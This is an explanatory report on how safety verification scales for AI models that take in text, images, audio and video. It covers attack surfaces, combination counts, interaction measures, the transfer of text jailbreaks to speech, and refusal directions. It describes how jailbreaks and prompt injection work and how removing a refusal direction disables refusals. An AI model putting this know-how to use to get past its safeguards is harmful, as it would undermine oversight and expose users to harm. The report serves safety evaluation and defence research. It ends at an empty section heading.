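# Whether AI safety gets harder to verify as one model takes in more kinds of input

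## What an any-to-any model is and what verifying its safety means

An any-to-any model is a single AI model that accepts and produces several kinds of data, or modalities, such as text, images, audio and video, in any mixture. An omni-modal model accepts all four but may answer only in text or speech. Both grew out of large language models, which at first handled only text. A model that also accepts images and audio can receive the same request as typed words, a photograph of a handwritten note, a voice recording, or a combination of these. Anyone who has to verify its safety therefore needs to know whether each added modality makes verification harder, and by how much.

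The question is now practical. On 2 December 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Live, a model for spoken conversation. It takes in audio, images, video and text and replies in audio and text, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, a software directory entry that draws on Google's model card. Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, mention smart eyewear as part of the launch, so the model may receive whatever the wearer sees and hears. Gemini Omni Flash, from May 2026, takes the same four inputs and produces video with sound, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026). It can also change what a person in a video says, but Google is restricting this ability while it studies how to offer it safely. Google advertises the Omni family with the slogan "Create anything from anything", but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page adds that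 it starts with video, so full any-to-any output is still partly an aim.

Some leading models still handle far fewer kinds of data. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, takes text and images and answers in text, with no audio or video, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

### How a picture or a sound enters a model

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. For images and sound, most designs add an encoder, a smaller neural network that turns each input into a series of vectors. The language model processes these and the text vectors as one sequence. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes this as three operations. An encoder Eᵢ turns each input Xᵢ into a representation, Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ). A fusion step combines the representations,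 Z = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ). An output step produces the answer, Y = g(Z).

Google's Gemma 4 family, whose weights anyone can download, gives an idea of how large encoders are. In the two smallest models, the audio encoder has 305 million parameters and processes sound in 40-millisecond slices (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The vision encoder has 150 million parameters in those models and 550 million in the largest ones, and it turns a picture into at most 1,120 tokens.

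A language model can't use an encoder's vectors until training aligns the two. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually do this for speech. They first freeze the language model and train only the audio encoder and a small projection, so that sound produces vectors similar to those the language model already uses for text. Then they unfreeze the language model and train everything together. If this works, the spoken and typed forms of "What is the capital of Peru?" produce similar vectors in the middle and late layers, and the answers agree.

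The older arrangement is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model reads only that transcript. Chen and colleagues note that the extra step takes time and that the transcript loses acoustic detail. For example, a sarcastic "great, thanks" looks the same as a sincere one in writing. This loss makes safety testing easier, because tests on text cover everything that reaches the text model, apart from the recogniser's mistakes. A model that takes in the sound itself also receives tone of voice, background noise and other voices in the room, any of which might affect its answer.

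A few recent models drop the encoders. Google released one of them, Gemma 4 12B, in June 2026. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents it as a unified model small enough for a laptop. It cuts a picture into squares 48 pixels wide and sound into 40-millisecond slices, and feeds each piece to the language model after little more than one matrix multiplication. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, found that the modalities stay mostly separate in the early layers. When they changed the text and image that accompanied each of 1,000 speech recordings, Gemma's internal representation of the speech hardly changed through the first 12 of its 48 layers, with a similarity well above 0.9 out of 1. After that it drifted steadily. On 1,142 questions that need both a picture and a sound to answer, processing each modality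 in isolation through the early layers did not reduce accuracy. In a second encoder-free model, Inkling-Small, the speech representation stayed close to constant until the last layer.

So even without a separate encoder, Gemma 4 12B processes each modality separately at first and combines them later. Much of the disagreement about verification is about which of these two stages the failures come from.

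*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to build the output side of an any-to-any model. Some developers connect a language model to a separate image or video generator. Others train one network to produce text, image and video tokens in a single stream. Either way, a tester has to inspect pictures and sound as well as text, since harmless text may come with a harmful picture.

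### The vocabulary of safety testing

An invented example illustrates all the terms. A bakery runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. Its only restriction is that it must never give away the recipe for the house cake.

Safety training is the stage at which developers teach a model which requests to decline. Liu and colleagues describe the usual process as further training on examples of good answers, followed by training on human preferences between answers. The bakery's assistant would be trained on many requests for the recipe, each with a polite refusal, such as "I can't share that", as the preferred reply.

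A jailbreak is an input that gets past this training. For example, a customer jailbreaks the assistant by rewording the question until it recites the recipe. Liu and colleagues formally define jailbreaking as a search for inputs that make the output as harmful as possible while looking innocent enough to stay below a filter's threshold.

In prompt injection, the instruction comes from the material the model is processing rather than from the user. Suppose a customer photographs a flyer and asks the assistant to summarise it, and small print on the flyer reads "answer only in rhyme". If the assistant starts rhyming, it has obeyed whoever wrote the flyer instead of the customer. Every modality that carries words can carry such instructions, including ones the user never notices.

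A guardrail is a separate model or filter that screens inputs or outputs. The bakery might run a program that blocks any answer from the assistant containing the cake's full list of ingredients.

Measuring any of this requires a judge to label which answers count as failures. The judge may be a person, a simple word search or another model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge labels a success for the attacker. If 100 customers try to get the recipe and the judge finds it in seven answers, the rate is 7%.

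The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of model. Chen and colleagues scored the same responses with two judges. The first counted an attack as successful unless the response contained a stock refusal phrase. The second, StrongREJECT, rated how harmful the content was on a scale from 0 to 1. For one written attack that they converted to speech, the first judge gave a success rate of 94% and the second gave an average harmfulness score of 0.45, both averaged over five models and 100 requests. A made-up, incorrect recipe, for example, counts as a successful attack under the first judge but gets a low harmfulness score from the second. A comparison between modalities therefore means little unless the same judge scored both.

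Developers tend to report these topics under separate headings. For example, the table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists vision in one chapter and jailbreaks and prompt injection in another.

### Three things people mean by "verify"

In the strictest sense, verifying a model's safety means proving it. A proof covers every input in a defined set, including those nobody has tested. The set might be every version of one photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a fixed small amount, which is a common way to define a subtle manipulation. If there were a proof that the bakery's assistant keeps the recipe to itself for every picture in that set, no further testing within the set would be needed, but the proof would not cover a different photograph. Proofs also rest on assumptions that someone has to check. Chen and colleagues prove, for instance, that if the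 spoken and written forms of a message lead to similar enough internal representations, the chance of an unsafe answer can differ only slightly between them. This limits the gap between the two channels but not how often the model fails in both.

More often, "verify" means estimating a failure rate. The tester states a distribution of inputs, draws a sample from it, and counts the failures. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate. Five failures in 100 independent draws are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. With no failures in 3,000 draws, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A large recent example is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 that combined four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful intents in ten categories.

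Such a number holds for the stated inputs, attacks and judge. Applying it to another distribution of inputs requires a further argument, and spoken requests are a different distribution from typed ones. The average case can also differ from the worst case. A model that fails on one request in 10,000 will probably pass a test of 1,000, but someone who finds the request that makes it fail can send it every time.

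The third meaning is that people tried to break the model and failed. This is informative only if they state how hard they tried. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI measures that effort in dollars. Its toolkit automatically recombined attack techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to a selection of models. FAR.AI looked for what it calls universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and calculated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

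It follows that those two models take a lot of effort to break for someone with that toolkit, but an attack may still exist. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies, describes work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which testers broke every frontier model they examined, though for some models the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A result of this third kind is best read as an estimate of the effort an attack takes, which can fall when a better searcher comes along. The estimate also depends on which kinds of input were searched, so a team that spent a month on typed prompts has learned little directly about sound.

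### Two expectations about added modalities

Suppose a developer has a trustworthy failure rate for typed requests and then adds audio. How much of the old result still stands?

Jain and colleagues argue that each modality enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the ways an input could make the model behave unsafely. Encoders often come from earlier systems that handled only images or sound, and they carry over those systems' weaknesses. The step that combines modalities can add more. Liu and colleagues also describe "complex interaction spaces" that an attacker can exploit. On this view, a tester has to examine each new modality and every combination of it with the others, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of modalities. Existing research gives little reassurance about the newer channels. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images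 or video and only nine involve audio.

The rival expectation is that most of the old result carries over. One language model produces the answer for every kind of input, and training has led it to process a spoken sentence much like the same sentence in writing. If its refusals depend on what a request means, the type of input should matter little. A developer could then test thoroughly in text, where testing takes little effort and the known attacks are most mature, and afterwards check only that each new modality delivers the same meaning. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this. On most of the models they tested, spoken versions of written attacks worked about as well as attacks devised for audio, and often better. This suggests that a weakness in one channel is likely to appear in another, which is bad for safety but makes the weakness easier to find.

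The layer measurements by Harwath and colleagues partly support both expectations. The later layers are shared, as the second view requires, but the early layers are separate, which leaves room for faults specific to one modality. Chen and colleagues treat close alignment as sufficient for attacks to transfer from text to audio, but do not claim that it is the only cause. The shared-mechanism argument is strongest for messages that have an exact written equivalent. It is weaker for a threatening tone of voice or a photograph whose meaning depends on the sentence spoken over it, because neither has such an equivalent.

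The two views differ, then, on the size of the interaction, which is the part of a combination's effect that the effects of its single modalities do not predict. This can be measured. If interactions are small, a developer can test text, images, audio and video separately and infer how the model will handle combinations. Otherwise, a model could pass all four tests and still fail on a picture with a voice-over.

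## How many combinations there are, and when the count matters

A combination is the set of modalities present in one input. Each modality is either present or absent, so m modalities give 2ᵐ possibilities, or 2ᵐ − 1 after removing the empty input. Four modalities give 15 combinations: four single modalities, six pairs, four triples and one with all four. Eleven of the 15 mix two or more modalities. A fifth modality, such as readings from a motion sensor, can be added to any of the existing 15 or appear alone, which brings the total to 31.

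An any-to-any model with m modalities can answer any combination of inputs with any combination of outputs, so it has (2ᵐ − 1)² input-output routes. That is 225 for four modalities and 961 for five. Released models have fewer. Gemini 4 Live has four input modalities and two output modalities, which gives 15 × 3 = 45 routes. GPT-6.2 Astra has two inputs and one output, which gives three.

The count grows further over a conversation. If a user can choose any of the 15 combinations of four modalities at each of three turns, there are 15³ = 3,375 possible sequences of inputs.

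The number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, grows much more slowly:

| Modalities | Combinations | Of which mixed | Pairs | Input-output routes | Three-turn sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 49 | 343 |
| 4 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 225 | 3,375 |
| 5 | 31 | 26 | 10 | 961 | 29,791 |

Ten modalities have 1,023 possible combinations but only 45 pairs. Testing would therefore be manageable if there were good reason to think that no problem requires more than two modalities at once.

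All of these numbers are counts of places to look for weaknesses, and a model may have far fewer separate weaknesses. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares added modalities to extra doors and windows in a house, but one key may open all the doors. A model that fails to recognise a certain disguised request might fail on it in all 15 combinations, and a single repair might fix them all.

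The size of an attack surface also doesn't predict the number of recorded failures. In August 2026 the security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, although it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says few successful attacks reach a public database because teams work hard to stop them.

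### Three models of how channels combine

The number of combinations a tester has to examine depends on how failures in different channels are related. Three simple models illustrate this, using the example of the bakery assistant that must not give away its cake recipe.

In the weakest-channel model, a combination of modalities fails as often as its most vulnerable channel. Suppose the assistant gives away the recipe for 5% of requests made by voice, 4% of those in pictures, 3% in video and 2% in text, and every request that works in another channel also works by voice. Then any combination that includes voice fails 5% of the time. Four tests, one for each modality, are enough to give the rates for all 15 combinations. Adding a fifth modality takes one more test, and it makes the assistant less safe only if the new channel fails more often than voice.

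The independent model assumes that each channel's faults are unrelated to the others'. If channels fail with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). If each channel fails 5% of the time, this chance is 9.75% for two channels, 14.3% for three and 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴) for four. In this model, each added modality makes the assistant less safe but hardly any harder to verify, because four tests, one per channel, are still enough to calculate the failure rate of every combination.

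Pharmacologists have a similar problem when they give two drugs together. *Drug Combinations* describes a formula by Bliss that includes both of these models as special cases. If the stronger drug alone affects a share E₁ of subjects and the weaker one a share E₂, the two together affect E₁ + E₂(1 − E₁)(1 − r), where r is the correlation between susceptibility to the two drugs. When r = 1, the weaker drug adds nothing, and when r = 0, the drugs act independently. For two channels that each fail on 5% of requests, the combined failure rate is 5% at r = 1, 7.4% at r = 0.5 and 9.75% at r = 0.

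In the combination-only model, only particular mixtures of inputs cause harm. For example, a customer sends the assistant a photo of a shopping list and asks aloud, "Which of these aren't in the house cake?" The photo reveals nothing by itself and the question can't be answered without it, but together they could draw out most of the recipe. A tester could find a failure rate of zero in all four single-channel tests and still know nothing about this fault. If such faults never require more than two modalities, six more tests cover them. If they can require three or four, the tester has to examine all 11 mixed combinations. This is the only model in which the count from the start of the section measures how much testing is needed.

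Evaluators can detect combination-only failures without knowing how the channels are related. If a combination fails only on requests that would also fail in at least one of its channels alone, its failure rate can't exceed the sum of the channels' individual failure rates. For four channels at 5%, that limit is 20%. If the measured rate is 30%, at least a tenth of all requests must fail only in combination. A rate below the limit may still include some of these failures.

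A combination can also fail less often than its weakest channel, for instance when a picture makes the harmful purpose of an ambiguous question obvious, so the model declines. But NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that having the same information in several modalities doesn't necessarily protect a model when an attacker manipulates only one of them. That is closer to the weakest-channel model than to a majority vote. NIST also notes that researchers have built attacks on several modalities at once, and concludes that defences designed for single-modality changes are unlikely to withstand them.

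### Measuring an interaction

To tell these models apart, a tester needs a definition of interaction. A common one uses log-odds. If a model fails with probability p, the odds of failure are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Percentages cannot go below 0 or above 100, but log-odds can take any value, so a fixed step in log-odds is possible from any starting point.

The definition also needs a baseline in which neither channel carries anything relevant. A tester can use placeholders, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, a benchmark for guardrails, did for another purpose: they replaced pictures with blank ones of the same size and recordings with silence of the same length. Let p₀₀ be the failure rate with two placeholders, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the rates with only one channel active, and p₁₁ the rate with both. The two-way interaction is

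I₂ = L(p₁₁) − L(p₁₀) − L(p₀₁) + L(p₀₀).

This is the logarithm of a ratio that *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives for patients who receive two treatments.

Suppose every test of the bakery's assistant includes the same typed question. With a blank picture and silence, the assistant gives away the recipe 2% of the time. Either a relevant picture or a relevant recording alone raises the rate to 5%. The log-odds are −3.89 for the 2% rate and −2.94 for each 5% rate. With no interaction, the picture and recording together would have log-odds of about −2.00, which is a rate of 12%. If the measured rate for the two together is 20%, with log-odds of −1.39, the interaction is +0.61, so the odds of failure are 1.84 times what they would be with no interaction.

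| Measured rate with both channels active | What it would support | Two-way interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | The weakest channel decides | −0.95 |
| 7.9% | The channels fail independently | −0.46 |
| 12% | Some requests fail only in combination | 0 |
| 20% | More requests fail only in combination | +0.61 |

The 7.9% counts the 2% baseline failures once. As the table shows, zero interaction on this scale does not mean independence. It also doesn't rule out combination-only failures, since 12% is more than 5% plus 5%. In the purest case of the combination-only model, each single channel would stay at the 2% baseline and only the pair would rise. If the pair reached 20%, the interaction would be +2.5.

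The choice of scale can change the sign of the interaction. A measured rate of 10% would be higher than the 8% predicted by adding the effects in percentage points, but lower than the 12% predicted on the log-odds scale. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, makes the general point that two factors can be additive on one scale and interact on another. A report of an interaction therefore has to name its scale, and it's safest to give the four rates as well.

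A three-way interaction is the amount by which a third channel changes the interaction between the other two:

I₃ = L(p₁₁₁) − L(p₁₁₀) − L(p₁₀₁) − L(p₀₁₁) + L(p₁₀₀) + L(p₀₁₀) + L(p₀₀₁) − L(p₀₀₀).

Suppose, in the same example, that the failure rate is also 5% with a relevant video alone, and 12% with the video and either the picture or the recording. It is still 20% with the picture and recording together. Without a three-way interaction, the model would fail 39% of the time with all three. If the measured rate were 50%, I₃ would be +0.43, and no test of single channels or pairs could have revealed that interaction.

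It also helps to decide beforehand how large an interaction must be to matter. An ecology paper, *Gene‐to‐Population Level Responses to Multiple Stressors on the Rocky Shore*, described interactions as mild if the confidence interval for the odds multiplier overlapped the range from 0.95 to 1.05. A wider range may be reasonable for safety testing, particularly where failures are rare and multiplying their odds by 1.2 adds few of them.

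### Languages, renderings and continuous signals

Inputs also vary in ways other than modality, and the same formula applies to those. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) studied language and modality together. They wrote 363 adversarial scenarios as text alone and as text with an image, in English and in Mexican Spanish, and sent them to four models. Nine native speakers per language rated the responses, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack.

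Calculated from their published rates, the interaction between switching to Spanish and adding an image is +0.28 for Pixtral Large, +0.09 for GPT-5, −0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.14 for Qwen Omni. Different people rated the two languages, but any general difference in their strictness should largely cancel out, because the formula compares responses with and without an image within each language. These interactions are modest, but averages over a whole test set can hide larger effects. Role-play attacks had 0.45 times the odds of success in Spanish that they had in English, while attacks with a harmful image had 1.58 times the odds.

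The ranking of the models also changed with language. Attacks on Pixtral Large succeeded more often than those on Qwen Omni in English (50.5% against 31.2%) but less often in Spanish (32.0% against 35.6%). Ford and colleagues conclude that an evaluation that treats language and modality as independent misdescribes the attack surface. The change in ranking supports this conclusion for language. The interactions with modality are weaker evidence, and the study can't show how image and text interact because it had no image-only condition.

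*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), an earlier English-only round by two of the same researchers, found that the effect of an image differed greatly between models. In the fitted results, adding an image lowered GPT-4o's log-odds by 2.39 and raised Qwen VL Plus's by 1.00. A developer therefore can't assume that adding a modality will affect a new model the way it affected another.

The number of possible inputs grows quickly with the number of renderings, or ways of putting a message into a modality. An image, for example, might be a photograph, a drawing or a picture of written words. If each of m modalities has k renderings, each modality is either absent or present in one of k forms, so there are (k + 1)ᵐ − 1 possible inputs. With four modalities, going from one rendering each to two raises the count from 15 to 80, while adding a fifth modality with one rendering raises it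 only to 31. Four modalities with five renderings each give 1,295 possible inputs. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) selects 24 variations for each request.

Languages work the same way. If the whole input is in one of 20 languages, the 15 combinations become 300. If each modality can carry a different language, they become 21⁴ − 1 = 194,480.

Most of these distinctions may not matter. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) kept the harmful text fixed and varied how the accompanying image was constructed. One property of the image had no effect in a controlled comparison, and another mattered for only one model. Results like these let a tester merge categories, but only for the models tested.

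Counting stops being useful for continuous signals. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 colour values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, a change nobody would notice, the number of versions of that picture has more than 14,000 digits. A model that takes only text and images already has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively.

Two such signals can also vary together. *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint attack as a search for a small change to the image and a small change to the text at the same time, with a limit on the size of each. A tester who changes only one at a time covers just the cases in which the other stays the same, which are a small fraction of the possible combinations.

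### Claims that modalities expand the attack surface

Many papers state that added modalities expand the attack surface, but few measure by how much. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue, as Jain and colleagues do, that each modality brings its own vulnerabilities. They add that attackers can exploit inconsistencies between modalities, and that signals that look harmless separately can cause harm together. They support this with a classification of known attacks, mostly on models that handle text and images. The attacks prove that such vulnerabilities exist, but a list of successful attacks isn't enough to determine how often they work or whether a third or fourth modality expands the attack surface as much as the second did. Jiang and colleagues also state that integration expands the surface, citing earlier work. *Adversarial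 Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) similarly argues that attackers can target any modality and affect one or more.

Microsoft's *Frontiers of multimodal learning* warns that combining types of content can cause harm even when the inputs are safe. Its evidence is about social bias. For example, when researchers asked the image generator DALL-E v2 for photos of a chief executive officer, human raters saw no women in the results. This is a measured failure in generating images from text, and it might be visible only across many outputs, but it doesn't show that failures multiply with the number of modalities.

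*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* also cites a measurement in which adding images relevant to the request raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, by more than 30% on average. This is good evidence that images opened a serious weakness in that model, which its safety training on text did not prevent. But the result covers only one added modality on one model, and the average for the four models in Ford and colleagues' study fell slightly, from 26.0% with text alone to 24.4% with an image.

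NIST warns that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on manipulated inputs, may become prohibitively expensive as the number of modality combinations grows. This argument applies in full only if protection learned on one combination doesn't carry over to others.

Wang and colleagues write that attackers can exploit "richer input compositions" and that existing safety datasets mostly pair text with one other modality. To widen this coverage, they added data that includes nine of the 15 combinations. Five of these mix modalities, and all five include text, so the added data leaves out, for example, a picture with a voice-over and no typed words.

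## Mathematical results on models that share one representation

Chen and colleagues proved that the closer a model's representations of spoken and written messages are, the less its rates of unsafe answers to the two can differ. They call the effect the alignment curse, because the training that helps a model understand speech also helps attacks written for text succeed in speech.

### The inequality

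Imagine typing a set of messages into a model and then playing it recordings of the same messages. At a given layer, the recordings produce one distribution of internal representations, P, and the typed versions produce another, Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much P differs from Q. It compares the probability of each representation z under the two distributions, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and averages the result over P:

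KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) ln(P(z) / Q(z)).

For continuous representations, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. For example, if Q is a fair coin and P is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8), or about 0.02. If P lands heads 82% of the time, the divergence is about 0.22.

Chen and colleagues prove that if KL(P‖Q) is at most δ, the probability of an unsafe answer differs between the spoken and typed messages by at most √(δ/2).

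In the proof, each representation z has a fixed probability f(z) of leading to an unsafe answer, whichever channel it came from, because the later layers receive only z. The failure rates for speech and text are the averages of f over P and over Q. Since f lies between 0 and 1, these averages differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of representations. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, that distance is at most √(KL/2). This limit is close to the actual distance for the 60% coin, where both are 0.10 after rounding.

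The same proof works for any type of answer, including harmless ones such as a description of the weather, and for any two ways of presenting a message, not only text and speech. The inequality also covers the older cascade design. If the speech recogniser makes no mistakes, δ is zero and every written attack works equally well in speech.

### The bound in numbers

Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence for three written attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts text, images, audio and video. They also divided each attack's score in speech by its score in text:

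| What the written attack relies on | Estimated divergence | Largest difference allowed | Spoken score ÷ written score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Strategies evolved by software | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Code-like formatting | 3.33 | 1.29 | 0.58 |

The first two rows agree with the inequality. In the first, the persuasion attack scored 0.84 in speech and about the same in text. In the second, the written score can't exceed 1, so a ratio of 0.90 means a difference of at most 0.10, well within the limit of 0.33. The limit in the third row is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the inequality is informative only when the divergence is below 2.

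These scores are average StrongREJECT ratings from 0 to 1, not probabilities. The proof still works for them because it requires only a quantity between 0 and 1.

The divergence estimates are a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish spoken from typed representations and converted its predicted probabilities into a divergence. This method is unreliable for long vectors. It gave 0.85 instead of zero when they tested it on two identical distributions, so they compressed each representation to 15 numbers, which reduced the error to 0.006. But compression can reduce the divergence and not increase it, so the divergence between the full representations may be larger than 0.02. The limit of 0.10 is therefore an estimate, even though the inequality is proved.

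The inequality is also too loose for rare failures. It guarantees that the failure rates differ by at most one percentage point only if the divergence is at most 0.0002. The estimation error of 0.006 alone allows a gap of up to 5.5 points. A developer therefore can't use text results and this inequality to show that a voice assistant fails less than once in 1,000 requests, and will have to test it with speech.

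### Where attacks carried over and where they didn't

The full experiment covered GPT-4o-audio and four models with downloadable weights. In most of those four, the divergence was high in the early layers and fell in the middle and late ones. This fits the finding by Harwath and colleagues that modalities stay separate at first and mix later.

InteractiveOmni was the exception. Its estimated divergence was about 3 for all three attacks, and the persuasion attack scored only 42% as high in speech as in text. The model was safer against that attack in speech, apparently because it connected speech and text less well.

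The formatting attack carried over poorly to several models for a different reason. Speech generators skip punctuation and line breaks or read them out inconsistently, so the spoken version loses the structure that the attack relies on. Chen and colleagues also tried two attacks that hide the whole request in a character code, this time on the larger Qwen3-Omni. The scores fell from 0.58 in text to 0.09 in speech for one, and from 0.37 to 0.02 for the other. The simpler judge, which looks only for stock refusal phrases, counted 99% of the second attack's spoken attempts as successes because the model hadn't refused, even though it had produced almost nothing harmful.

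Across the three attacks, the correlation between the divergence and the ratio of spoken to written scores was −0.96 for one model and −0.94 for the other. Few of these measurements had a divergence between 1 and 2, so Chen and colleagues added noise to the recordings to fill the gap. The correlations were then −0.84 and −0.77. This is good evidence that attacks carry over better when the representations are closer, at least for these models and attacks.

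However, a large divergence doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail. On Qwen3-Omni, the divergence for the formatting attack stayed above the threshold of 2, but the attack still kept 84% of its written score in speech. The divergence includes every difference between two sets of representations, even those that don't affect the answer. If a model's representation keeps a trace of the speaker's voice, a classifier can easily tell speech from text, even if the model refuses the same requests in both.

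Chen and colleagues varied the persuasion attack across five synthetic voices, three speaking speeds and three speech generators. The attack's score stayed between 0.84 and 0.88 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and between 0.79 and 0.89 on Qwen3-Omni, so a tester could probably treat such recordings as one rendering for these two models. On InteractiveOmni, however, the score ranged from 0.25 to 0.42 when only the speed changed.

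### What this could save a tester

Attackers benefit from the connection between speech and text even when a product accepts only speech. They can develop a written attack on another model, convert it to audio and play it to their target. Chen and colleagues did this with attacks developed on Qwen3-Omni. Spoken persuasion attacks averaged 0.71 across four other models, compared with 0.43 for the best of three attacks designed for audio.

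The same inequality applies to defences. If the probability of an unsafe answer to typed messages is at most ε, the probability for the spoken versions is at most ε + √(δ/2). For instance, if the bakery's assistant gives away the recipe for 2% of typed requests and the divergence is 0.02, it gives it away for at most 12% of the spoken ones. This is a weak guarantee, but the real rate may be much closer to 2%.

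Chen and colleagues tested whether a defence carries over from text to speech by training small classifiers to recognise harmful requests from a model's internal representations of text, then applying them to speech. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. With the simpler type of classifier, F1 fell only from 0.79 on text to 0.77 on speech for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but from 0.80 to 0.62 for InteractiveOmni. A more flexible type scored higher overall, but its F1 also fell on all four models, including from 0.86 to 0.73 on Qwen3-Omni.

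If a tester could treat speech as another form of text, four modalities would become three and the 15 combinations would become seven. Several things stand in the way:

- The result covers only spoken messages that have a written version with the same meaning.
- It compares averages over a set of messages. A model could fail on 5% of requests in each channel but on different requests, and an attacker would look for the ones that fail in speech.
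- The experiments compared speech with text and didn't include images or video. A tester could apply the inequality to a picture with a spoken question and the same picture with a typed one, but would have to estimate the divergence again for that pair.

### A shared refusal direction

Because the KL divergence includes irrelevant differences, comparing only the part of the representation that controls refusals may be more useful. Researchers can look for this part by averaging a model's internal vectors for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones, which gives a refusal direction. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) builds on earlier work that found that removing this direction from a text model's internal vectors stops the model from refusing.

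*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports that omni-modal models have the same refusal direction across modalities, but that the refusal signal shrinks in the middle layers. A model can therefore have the right mechanism for refusing and still use it too weakly. Adding small components that adjust the signal's strength raised the refusal rate for harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2%.

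Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested whether refusals depend on such a direction. They paired 588 harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects and converted them all to speech. In five audio models, they removed the refusal direction at one place at a time and measured how much this lowered a score for the model's tendency to begin its reply with a refusal. On Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the score by 7.10, from an initial 6.85. Removing the corresponding direction where the sound enters the language model lowered it by only 0.013.

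They then calculated the direction from typed requests alone and removed it while the model listened to speech. This had 99% of the effect of removing the direction calculated from speech. Using the speech direction on typed requests worked less well, at 73%. So this model's refusal of spoken requests relies largely on something it already has for text.

Foo and Lee point out most of the following limitations. All the speech was synthetic and matched the text word for word, so the model may have formed an internal transcript. The harmless requests came from templates, and with more natural ones the effect at layer 16 fell to 1.79. A shift in the first-word measure also doesn't always change the answer. Removing the direction shifted this measure by a similar amount in three models, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, 10% of another model's, and none of the third's.

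The refusal direction transfers less well to images. D'Incà and colleagues took refusal directions from text and strengthened them in three models while the models described safe and unsafe pictures. At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often. But at one layer of Gemma 3, it also made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe ones. The representations of both safe and unsafe pictures pointed towards refusal, apparently just because the inputs were pictures. Subtracting the average representation of randomly coloured images removed most of this shared component and made the two groups easier to tell apart. A method based on this correction raised Qwen3-VL's refusals of video jailbreaks by 59.4%, without using any harmful images or videos for training.

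Adding a harmless image to a prompt, by contrast, tends to make a model answer rather than refuse. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the shift caused by the image with the text refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Similarly, *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) attributes part of the safety gap between text and other inputs to a shift away from the text refusal direction.

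These studies suggest that safety training in text provides much of what a model needs to refuse requests in other channels. But each channel can strengthen or weaken the signal to refuse, and images can do either. A developer who adds a channel may not have to repeat every text test, but should at least measure how often the model refuses the same requests in that channel.

### Disturbances in the sound itself

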